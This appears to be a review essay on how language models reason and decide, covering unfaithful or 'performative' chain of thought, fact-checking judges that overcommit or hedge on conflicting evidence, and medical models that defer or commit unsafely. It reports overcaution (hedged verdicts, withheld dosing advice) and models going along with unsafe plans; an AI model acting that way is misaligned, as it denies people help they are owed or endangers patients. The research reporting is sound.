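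Reinforcement learning may contribute to the problem. When developers added it to models that had already learned from worked solutions, the pass rate fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han, Lee and Do suggest that this happens because the training rewards format and a correct final answer but not consistency. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports more contradictions after reinforcement learning in models that also process images.

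### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

If a model settles on an answer early, researchers should be able to detect that answer inside the model before it appears in the text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning questions. After each written step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They treated the model as settled if this probability was above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text already contained the correct answer.

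The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the disagreements with five overlapping tests, and 58% of the results fell into one group, where the probability changed by less than 0.02 between steps. They interpret these as steps the model wrote after it had settled on its answer.

To see whether such steps affect the answer, they replaced one step with text of the same length from the reasoning on another question, left the other steps unchanged, and had the model answer again. Across 1,733 responses, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so most single steps made little difference. The 0.2-point drop is an average of large effects in opposite directions. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on one set of logic puzzles and rose by 9.7 on a test of tracking objects.

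A more basic limitation is that the signal tracks the probability of the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gives. If a model settles on a wrong answer early, the signal stays low, so it can't show whether an early decision caused a wrong verdict after sound reasoning.

The signal may also be stable at a low level. A step still counts towards the 58% if the text has mentioned the correct answer but that answer's probability stays at 0.1. About 85% of the steps in this group came from responses where the signal did not pass the threshold at least two steps before the text gave the answer. The 58% figure may therefore greatly overstate how often models keep writing after they have settled on an answer.

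In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid the first limitation by predicting the answer the model itself eventually gives. They trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal numbers, on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also interrupted the reasoning at various points to make the model answer, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether the unfinished text had reached an answer.

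On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the predictions started close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Models thus seem to settle on an answer early mainly for questions that are easy for them.

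Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Ending the reasoning at that step shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance. Training can also reduce the text that follows a settled answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, gave no reward to responses that continued at length after that point, which shortened the reasoning by 4–19% in three of four areas without lowering accuracy.

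### Answering sub-questions in separate conversations

If an early answer can influence the steps that follow, it may help to have the model answer the sub-questions without seeing the whole question. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2023. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, give the example of whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. Their method, *factored decomposition*, has three stages:

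1. The model lists sub-questions, such as what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.
2. It answers each one in a separate conversation. If a later sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model fills that answer in first.
3. It receives the original question again, together with all the sub-answers, and gives its verdict.

The researchers tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single conversation:

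| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changed after a mistake was put in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt was biased | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

The second row measures *faithfulness*, or how closely the stated reasoning reflects what determines the answer. If a mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part. In the third row, the prompt pushed the model towards an answer, for example with a suggestion from the user. Splitting the question within one conversation made the answer depend more on the reasoning, but didn't make the model less easily swayed by these prompts. Splitting it across separate conversations did both, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with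 chain of thought.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that asking sub-questions in separate conversations doesn't help if the sub-question itself carries the bias. In an experiment they cite, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman even when the candidates' genders were swapped, but its explanations mentioned only things like skills and age. A sub-question about the qualifications of "a 54-year-old man" could produce the same bias.

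In their remedy, the model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes every detail of the question that the explanation doesn't give as a reason, and the first model answers the shortened question. They tested this on questions with a hint that favoured one option, and measured the correlation between each detail's effect on the answer and how often the explanation gave it as a reason. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. However, they chose these questions, about 100 per model, because the hint had changed the model's answer. The method could also delete a detail that the answer needs, if the explanation leaves it out.

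### When decomposition should help

If only the last step fails, the model has already written the right sub-answers. Asking for them again should change little, but a program that computes the verdict from them should help, as the solver did for trial eligibility.

If the model settles on its answer first, asking sub-questions in the same conversation may not help much, because the model can ignore the sub-answers or interpret them to fit that answer. Asking each sub-question in a separate conversation should work better, if the model then bases its final answer on the sub-answers. In factored decomposition, the final prompt includes the original question, so the model could still give the answer it would have given without the sub-answers.

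*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tests whether a separate final call helps models follow new evidence that contradicts the conclusion of earlier reasoning. The models either continued from that reasoning as their own or received the same text as input to a separate call. Models from three families followed the new evidence far more often in the separate call. Distracting material in the evidence weakened this effect.

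Neither explanation gives a reason to expect that breaking a question into sub-questions will supply a missing fact. In tests by Madhwal and colleagues, answering the sub-questions one at a time even lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on MuSiQue.

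## Fact-checking claims with evidence on both sides

Most of the questions so far had a definite answer, so a model that hedged was wrong. Fact-checkers also meet claims where the right verdict is that there is evidence on both sides. An example is "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence collected for this claim indicates that masks don't cause hypoxia in healthy people, but also that wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in people with lung disease.

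Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave this claim and both pieces of evidence to a panel of three LLM judges, which chose by majority vote from four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough evidence. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96 out of 1, but the official label is "conflicting".

In simplified form, two sub-questions determine the label:

| Does the evidence contain material support? | Does it contain material refutation? | Verdict |
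|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supported |
| No | Yes | Refuted |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting |
| No | No | Not enough evidence |

"Material" means important enough to affect the verdict. A judge overcommits if it answers "supported" or "refuted" when one of the last two rows applies. Xu calls overcommitment on conflicting claims "Cherry-pick Override" because the judge picks one side and overrides the other. A better search might find the evidence missing for a "not enough evidence" claim, but it can't help with the mask claim, where both sides are already in the prompt.

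### How often judges take a side

The claims come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset built from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with questions and answers that human annotators wrote using web sources. Xu gave the judges this evidence instead of making them search for it, so no judge could miss one side because of a bad search. The sample had 150 claims with conflicting evidence, 35 with too little evidence and 100 with one-sided evidence (50 supported and 50 refuted).

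The three judges on the panel were older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini). Xu also tested four newer models individually, with a prompt that strongly favoured the "conflicting" label. This prompt included descriptions of four situations that call for "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted" even if the claim is mostly misleading, and three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". A neutral prompt contained only the names of the four labels and a few words explaining each.

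The first three columns show how often each judge took a side when it shouldn't have:

| | Conflicting, detailed prompt | Conflicting, neutral prompt | Too little evidence, detailed prompt | One-sided claims judged correctly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 79% |
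| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral's low rate in the first column is partly general caution. It called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting, more than any other judge.

Judges also overcommit when there is too little evidence, so conflicting evidence can't be the only cause. The third column covers only 35 claims, and Mistral's 20% is seven of them. The older panel's rates were nearly equal, at 18.7% for claims with conflicting evidence and 17% for claims with too little evidence.

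Xu found a similar pattern with 250 claims based on Wikipedia. The judges took a side on 24% to 38% of the claims with conflicting evidence, and three of the four did so more often when there was too little evidence. But Xu created these conflicts by joining sentences from before and after an edit to an article. Some may pair an outdated fact with its correction. In those cases, a judge that follows the newer sentence is right.

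These rates may not apply to models that reason at length. Xu turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and prompted the models for only one to three sentences of explanation before the verdict. Small differences between the models also mean little. When a different hosting service ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt, 22% of its verdicts changed, and its overcommitment rate on conflicting claims was 39% instead of 48%.

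### Asking about the evidence in a fresh conversation

A judge that takes a side on a conflicting claim may have misread the evidence as one-sided, or it may have recognised both sides and chosen one anyway. Only the second is an aggregation error. To find out which had happened, Xu used the following test:

1. The judge gives its verdict on a claim in the usual way.
2. In a new conversation, the same judge receives the claim and the evidence again. The prompt doesn't mention its verdict, the four labels or fact-checking.
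3. The judge answers whether the evidence contains both material support and material refutation. It must quote a passage for each side, and a side without a quotation counts as absent.
4. Xu groups the claims by their official label and the judge's original verdict, then compares how often the judge found both sides in each group.

GPT-5.6 Terra had given one-sided verdicts on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, yet it found evidence on both sides for 29 of them (66%). Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of 45 (62%). When a one-sided verdict had been right, the models reported evidence on both sides for only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively, so they weren't answering yes to everything.

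When asked, Terra found both sides in 79% of the claims it had correctly called conflicting, not much more than the 66% for its overcommitted verdicts. Its ability to see the conflict therefore explains little of the difference between its right and wrong verdicts. For the remaining third of its overcommitted verdicts, Terra showed no sign in this test that it recognised the conflict.

The test did not work for the other two judges. Before running it, Xu required each judge to find both sides in at least 70% of the conflicting claims it had labelled correctly. The rate was 56% for gpt-oss-120b and 54% for Mistral Small 4. If a judge often fails to report a conflict it identified earlier, its "no" on another claim is weak evidence that it missed the conflict there, so Xu draws no conclusion about these two models.

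Even for Terra and Claude, the test can't show what the judge detected when it decided, because the second question prompts it to look for two sides. With that prompt, a judge might detect the warning about lung disease that it missed when asked whether masks cause hypoxia.

Xu also tried to observe the decision in the probabilities of the verdict's words. In gpt-oss-120b, the chosen label always had a probability of nearly 1. In 57 verdicts that wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely continuations. But the judge had to write its reasons before the label, so the label only repeated a decision already stated in those reasons.

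Researchers can look for signs of a conflict inside a model before it gives a verdict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examines at which layer the activations of Llama 3.1 8B begin to differ between inputs with and without conflicting information. Such a difference would show that the model has detected the conflict, but not that its verdict depends on it.

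### Overruling its own list

Another of Xu's experiments measures aggregation errors more directly. The judge first lists the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict. In a second conversation, it is given the claim, the evidence and its own list, and chooses a label using the detailed prompt.

Terra still gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true for 23 of Claude's 33 one-sided verdicts, 27 of gpt-oss-120b's 58 and 13 of Mistral's 37. Each judge's verdict therefore went against evidence it had listed on 9% to 18% of all the conflicting claims. In the other one-sided verdicts, the list left out the opposing evidence, so the error came before the last step.

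These figures probably overstate the aggregation errors somewhat, because a judge can list a minor point against a claim and reasonably decide that it doesn't change the verdict. Xu doesn't report how often the judges also listed opposing evidence when a one-sided verdict was right, which would show how common such minor points are.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to offer a "conflicting" label. The panel took a side on 89% of the conflicting claims when that label was missing, and on 19% when it was available.

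Defining "conflicting" clearly also helps. On the 150 conflicting claims, the detailed prompt prevented between 23 and 57 overcommitted verdicts per judge compared with the neutral prompt. Xu also tried a shorter version that kept a definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refuted", but dropped the four situations and the examples. This made little difference to Terra and Claude, but overcommitment rose from 48% to 62% for gpt-oss-120b and from 21% to 47% for Mistral.

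The detailed prompt produced more false "conflicting" labels than the neutral prompt, adding between 2 and 15 per 100 one-sided claims, depending on the judge. Xu writes the opposite in the discussion, but the reported differences are changes from the detailed prompt to the neutral one, and they are negative, so the neutral prompt produced fewer.

Xu tried several further remedies on the older panel. All of them used the four labels and the detailed prompt:

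| | Took a side on conflicting claims | One-sided claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Take a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Validator can veto a one-sided verdict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Validator, plus confidence of at least 0.85 | 8.7% | 64% |

Majority voting can override a correct minority view. In 13 of the 27 overcommitted verdicts for which Xu had all three votes, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake, so no voting rule could have helped. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict prevents many of the errors in which a correct judge is outvoted, but it also lets one mistaken judge overrule two correct ones.

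The confidence threshold works poorly because the judges are nearly as confident when they overcommit (0.90 on average) as when they are right to take a side (0.93). The mask verdict, at 0.96, would pass the threshold because a judge can be very sure that masks don't harm healthy people and still overlook the exception.

The validator is a separate call to Claude Haiku 4.5. It splits the claim into smaller claims and marks the evidence on each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If the evidence on any smaller claim is mixed, a fixed rule changes a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". The validator caught 13 of the panel's 28 overcommitted verdicts but also flagged 21 of the 100 one-sided claims.

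One false alarm concerned the claim that US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence strongly supported it, but the validator marked a minor detail as mixed, so the rule overturned a correct verdict. When the validator's findings alone determined the label, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%. In the clinical trials, a program could safely combine the findings because every criterion had to hold. Here the rule would also need to account for how much each part of a claim matters.

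Combining the validator with a confidence threshold gave the lowest overcommitment in the table. But Xu found no clear difference between this combination and a threshold alone at settings where both took a side about equally often.

### Listing the evidence first

On the whole, the four newer judges also took a side less often when they listed the evidence before deciding. The first four columns of the table show the number of overcommitted verdicts on conflicting claims, and the number of new ones can be calculated from the other three.

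| | Before | Fixed | New | After | False "conflicting" labels on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 | 7 | 27 | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 33 | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 | 16 | 58 | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 | 19 | 37 | 18% → 13% |

At best, the list fixed about half of a judge's overcommitted verdicts. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, because Xu ran each version only once and a judge can give a different verdict when asked again.

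Terra also labeled all kinds of claims "conflicting" more often, and its false "conflicting" labels more than doubled. On this sample, it had 17 fewer overcommitted verdicts and 11 more false "conflicting" labels, which looks like a modest gain because more than half of the claims were conflicting. In AVeriTeC's development set, only 7.6% of claims are conflicting and about 85% are one-sided. If Terra's rates stayed the same with that mix, the list would prevent about 9 overcommitted verdicts and add about 94 false "conflicting" labels per 1,000 claims.

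The same calculation makes the detailed prompt look less attractive. For Terra, the detailed prompt would prevent about 26 overcommitted verdicts per 1,000 claims compared with the neutral prompt, but add about 77 false "conflicting" labels. That may still be worthwhile if an overcommitted verdict does much more harm than a false "conflicting" label, for example if the label only sends the claim to a human fact-checker.

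### Whether the official labels are right

All of these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being correct. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had one annotator collect evidence and choose a verdict, then had another choose a verdict from that evidence alone. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the new annotators also disagreed.

To test the labels, other annotators redid 100 claims. Their agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for fact-checking, but a typical set of 100 claims includes only about seven with conflicting evidence, too few to show how reliable the label for conflicting evidence is.

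The label, in full "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", also covers claims that are true but misleading because they leave out important context. In one example from the dataset, a politician claimed in 2020 that the US had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose in 2018. A judge that answers "supported" may have read all of this evidence correctly and decided that the claim is literally true.

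Xu planned an independent human audit but completed only a trial round. Two reviewers used the same written guide to sort 20 claims into five categories, and they agreed on 10. On the simpler question of whether a claim should keep the "conflicting" label, they agreed on 15, but both said no each time. One reviewer thought three claims should keep the label, and the other chose two different ones.

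Agreement on 15 of 20 claims is no better than chance here. If one reviewer says yes to 15% of claims at random and the other to 10%, they will agree 78% of the time:

0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78

One person separately read the 20 claims and judged 9 of them too vague to be true or false. Some gave no time period, and others used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them.

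The mask claim shows how people can agree on the evidence but disagree on the verdict, because they differ on how important an exception must be before it counts. Someone who takes the claim to be about ordinary wearers can reasonably call it refuted, since the warning concerns a small group of patients, while someone who takes it to be about everyone will call it conflicting.

If many of the claims labeled "conflicting" are really refuted, Xu's overcommitment rates could be much too high. But faulty labels can't easily explain why the rates doubled or tripled for three of the four judges when only the prompt changed.

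### Other tests of conflicting evidence

Earlier fact-checking systems also did badly on claims with conflicting evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which people rated the evidence the systems found. When the raters considered the evidence conflicting, the systems answered "refuted" 53.6% of the time and "supported" 7.1%. When the raters saw too little evidence, the systems still answered "supported" or "refuted" 72% of the time. The sample was small, and the percentages for conflicting evidence are consistent with just 28 cases.

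This is weaker support for Xu than it looks, because many teams had ignored the two rarer labels on purpose. One team, Papelo, prevented its system from using them because its model predicted them too often, which is the opposite of overcommitment. A system's one-sided verdict may therefore reflect its designers' choice rather than its model's predictions. *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports a similar weakness on claims with images, with every system in the 2026 competition scoring close to zero on both labels.

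Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine methods, from simple word statistics to Llama 3.1 70B. The methods scored between 0 and 0.22 on AVeriTeC's conflicting label, where 1 would mean finding every conflicting claim without false alarms. The researchers suspect the label is poorly defined. They also found that systems overused "not enough information" and that many apparent errors came from doubtful labels. Giving Llama models the annotators' evidence instead of search results raised overall accuracy by 14 to 22 points, so many errors in a complete system start with the search.

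*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for a split between recognising a conflict and acting on it. The researchers had a model compare a claim with each source document separately, and a program labelled the claim conflicting if at least one document supported it and another contradicted it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method found 90% of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 examples.

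They then used the method to correct answers. A model answered a multiple-choice question using web documents, checked its answer for conflicts in the same way, and answered again using the results. Among the questions where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found conflicts, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy on the full test rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only prompted to weigh the evidence. Three other models gained 1 to 2.4 points. The models could evidently find conflicts that they had not taken into account in their first answers.

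The check can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the check, it changed its answer to yes because most of the documents wrongly stated that chewing it was illegal too.

Asking for balance helped less. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed. About half of the statements in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and telling the models to acknowledge disagreement changed that share by less than 2 percentage points. This measure may be unfair to balanced reports. If a report says that one source thinks cats understand human emotions and another thinks they don't, the measure can count this as two contested statements.

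A similar split appears when the user's instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models, especially commercial ones, were good at detecting contradictory instructions when asked to look for them, but that models usually didn't mention the contradiction when carrying out such instructions.

### Judges that hedge instead

Fact-checking systems also commonly hedge on claims that the evidence settles. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system with a small open-weight model as its judge on 293 claims. When relevant evidence was easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these. It hedged by itself in 15 cases and gave a definite verdict in the other 18, but the system's safety rules overturned those 18 verdicts.

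One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to the evidence, the holiday honours those contributions. The judge wrote in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information". The rule detected a real aggregation error but replaced one wrong verdict with another, even though the judge's reasoning contained the right one.

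On the AVeriTeC claims, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. Like the validator in *Cherry-pick Override*, they made the system more cautious but no better at identifying when caution was right. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges from eight model families and found hedging and overturned verdicts among them too, although they did not check whether that evidence was complete.

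### Why a judge might avoid "conflicting"

One possible cause is training that rewards confident guesses. Xu cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that standard tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know." Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer, so training on such scores teaches it to guess.

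This would explain why judges underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". But Xu didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't apply directly to fact-checking, where "conflicting" gets full credit when it is right, so the habit would have to carry over from other kinds of questions. The explanation also can't account for the judges that hedge too much, or for why a more detailed prompt cut overcommitment by more than half in three of the four judges.

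The rarity of conflicting claims may also matter. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61% of claims are refuted. A system that can't tell whether a claim is refuted or conflicting will usually score better by answering "refuted", so training or tuning on such data could favour one-sided verdicts.

Further training can make models better at labeling claims as conflicting. *OpenFC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning designed for fact-checking raised the score for conflicting claims on one dataset from 33 to 76 out of 100. Conflicting claims remained difficult on another dataset, so the improvement may depend on the subject or on how each dataset defines a conflict.

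Which side a model picks may depend on how recent the evidence is. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models summaries, figures and forecasts that pointed to different conclusions. The models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. A model that does this when fact-checking might dismiss a sound older study because of a weak new one, even if it can describe both correctly.

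## Cancer treatment decisions in which the model names the right option and does not choose it

Delaying a cancer treatment decision may lose the patient valuable time, but a hasty decision can lead to months on a drug that doesn't work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, looked for both kinds of error in nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and five models from Chinese companies.

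Of the 2,005 questions, 1,586 come from the guidelines of the NCCN, an alliance of US cancer centres. Each describes a patient at one point in treatment and asks for the next step. The reference answer is the step the guideline gives, which may be to treat, to move to another part of the guideline or to ask for a missing fact. The other 419 questions come from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer and ask which drugs to give. Their reference answer is the treatment the patient's doctors gave. Journals prefer unusual cases, so a model can be marked wrong for recommending the standard treatment.

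The models filled in a form with separate fields for the decision, the next step, any missing information and the reasoning, so a program could distinguish a treatment the model chose from one it only mentioned. The program checked whether the model was right to act or to stop, then compared the details with the reference answer. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the 245 marks they reviewed.

Scores were low. On the guideline questions, they ranged from 15.8% for Gemini 3.1 to 37.2% for Claude. On 42% of all the questions, no model got full marks.

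### The right step in the reasoning but not in the answer

Zhang and colleagues define the *knowledge-to-action gap* as the share of questions where the correct next step appears in the model's reasoning but its answer isn't correct. The gap ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

Models most often named the right option without choosing it in two kinds of case. When the guideline allowed two or three treatments, models listed the right one and then asked for more information. When the choice depended on several biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour such as mutations, models named the deciding biomarker but then listed several treatments without choosing between them.

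After surgery for stage III colon cancer, the guideline allows two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX. FOLFOX includes a drug that a pump infuses over about two days, and CAPOX replaces that drug with tablets. Suppose the patient has healthy kidneys, takes tablets reliably and doesn't want a pump. If a model writes that CAPOX suits this patient and then asks for "additional information", the hedge is an aggregation error, because the model's sub-answers settle the choice. But if the notes leave out kidney function, which affects whether the tablets are safe, the model is right to ask.

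It is unclear how much of the measured gap is this kind of hedging. Zhang and colleagues describe the questions with several permitted treatments as a test of choosing between them, but they also count these questions among the 84% of guideline questions where the model should ask for more information. If asking is correct, a model that asks can lose the mark only by getting the details wrong, for example by requesting the wrong facts.

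The program also counts a mention of the right step even if the model only lists it as one possibility or argues against it. The oncologists checked the marks for the answers but did not check whether the reasoning favoured the right step.

Qwen failed about 68% of the guideline questions, so even at face value, the 9.1% gap accounts for only about 13% of its failures.

### Models that rarely hedge

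Gemini 3.1 had the smallest gap and also the lowest score on the guideline questions. An answer counts toward the gap only if the model's reasoning contains the right step, and Gemini's reasoning probably contained it less often. If the reasoning behind every correct answer contained the right step, Gemini failed to act on that step about 16% of the time and Qwen about 22%, a much smaller relative difference than between their gaps of 3.1% and 9.1%.

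Gemini 3.1 also chose to treat or redirect the patient 33% of the time, and GPT-5.5 27%, compared with 5–9% for the other seven models. Zhang and colleagues counted treating or redirecting as correct on only about 16% of the guideline questions, so these two models acted too often and the other seven too rarely.

The two decisive models made an unsafe commitment on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4–8% for the others. The change from one version of Gemini to the next shows what kinds of mistakes these were:

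| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions correct | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Acted when it should have stopped | 56 | 158 |
| Chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible | 48 | 173 |
| Stopped to ask for evidence | 155 | 4 |

GPT-5.5's decisiveness had some benefits. It was the best model at sending patients to the right part of the guideline, although it did so on only 14–19% of such questions. Its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from those of four more cautious models. Zhang and colleagues blame tuning that favours action, but they observed only the models' behaviour, not their training.

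### When referral is the better verdict

Whether a model should choose or defer depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong treatment costs 10 points of harm, a referral to a specialist costs 2 because of the delay, and the right treatment costs nothing. If the model's preferred treatment has a probability p of being right, choosing it has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p):

| Chance that the treatment is right | Expected cost of choosing | Cost of referral | Better verdict |
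|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 | Refer |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 95% | 0.5 | 2 | Choose |

If the penalty is w points for a wrong treatment and r points for a referral, choosing a treatment is better than referring when its probability of being right, p, is above 1 − r/w. With w at 10 and r at 2, the threshold is 80%. In an emergency, where waiting is dangerous, the penalty for a referral might be 6 points, which would lower the threshold to 40%.

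In the colon cancer example, a model may be only 50% sure which combination is better but 96% sure that CAPOX is acceptable. The expected loss from a wrong treatment is then 0.4 points. Adding a 50% chance of losing 1 point because FOLFOX would have been slightly better brings the total to 0.9 points, so the model should still choose.

Suppose the model is considering a drug that doesn't work in tumours with a RAS mutation, and nobody has tested for one. If the chance of a mutation is 50%, the model loses 5 points on average by giving the drug. It should ask for the test, even if it has correctly named the drug that would suit a tumour without the mutation.

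Models don't seem to follow such a rule on their own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. On average, answering scores better than abstaining when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. The models answered almost everything, even when the penalty was 100.

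A program that applied the rule to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. On one very hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But a model that never answered would have scored zero. The rule can't correct overconfidence, because it relies on the stated confidence.

The difficulty may lie in doing the calculation alongside another task. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on science questions where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6–42% of the time. When the same choice was presented as a gamble with no science question, they refused 93–99% of the time. Using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision greatly improved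 scores when the penalty for errors was high, but slightly lowered them when it was low.

### Hedging and overcommitment in other medical tests

In several medical tests, models overcommitted more than they hedged. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still picked an option 55–81% of the time. A prompt that urged caution cut the average from about 70% to 48%. For four of the models, the prompt lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on questions that still had a correct option.

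Another of their test prompts described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Unlike a model that hedges between two good treatments, these models committed to an unsafe plan, even when they had named the dangerous condition.

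Prompting for caution can also cause excessive hedging. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) gave models notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most models still diagnosed over 60% of the patients whose notes psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the rates for those patients are less certain.

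Seo (2026) found that models overcommitted when checking whether insurance should pay for cancer drugs. When the records lacked a necessary fact, the models tended to infer that the patient was eligible instead of withholding judgement.

Deferring can be harmful too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of them. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors, but a model can omit a necessary test because it failed to identify it, so this figure doesn't measure how often models hedge.

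*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) comes closer to measuring advice that a model could give but withholds. In one case, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't get an appointment for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five attempts, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked. Across 22 such pairs of questions and five models, the answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse on a four-point scale of harm from omissions. A second LLM judge put the difference at 0.22 overall and at only 0.06 for Claude.

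The refusal may be reasonable under the expected-cost rule. According to Gringras's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. A mistake is also more dangerous for a patient alone at home than for one under a psychiatrist's care, so the model should be more certain before it gives a schedule to a patient alone at home.

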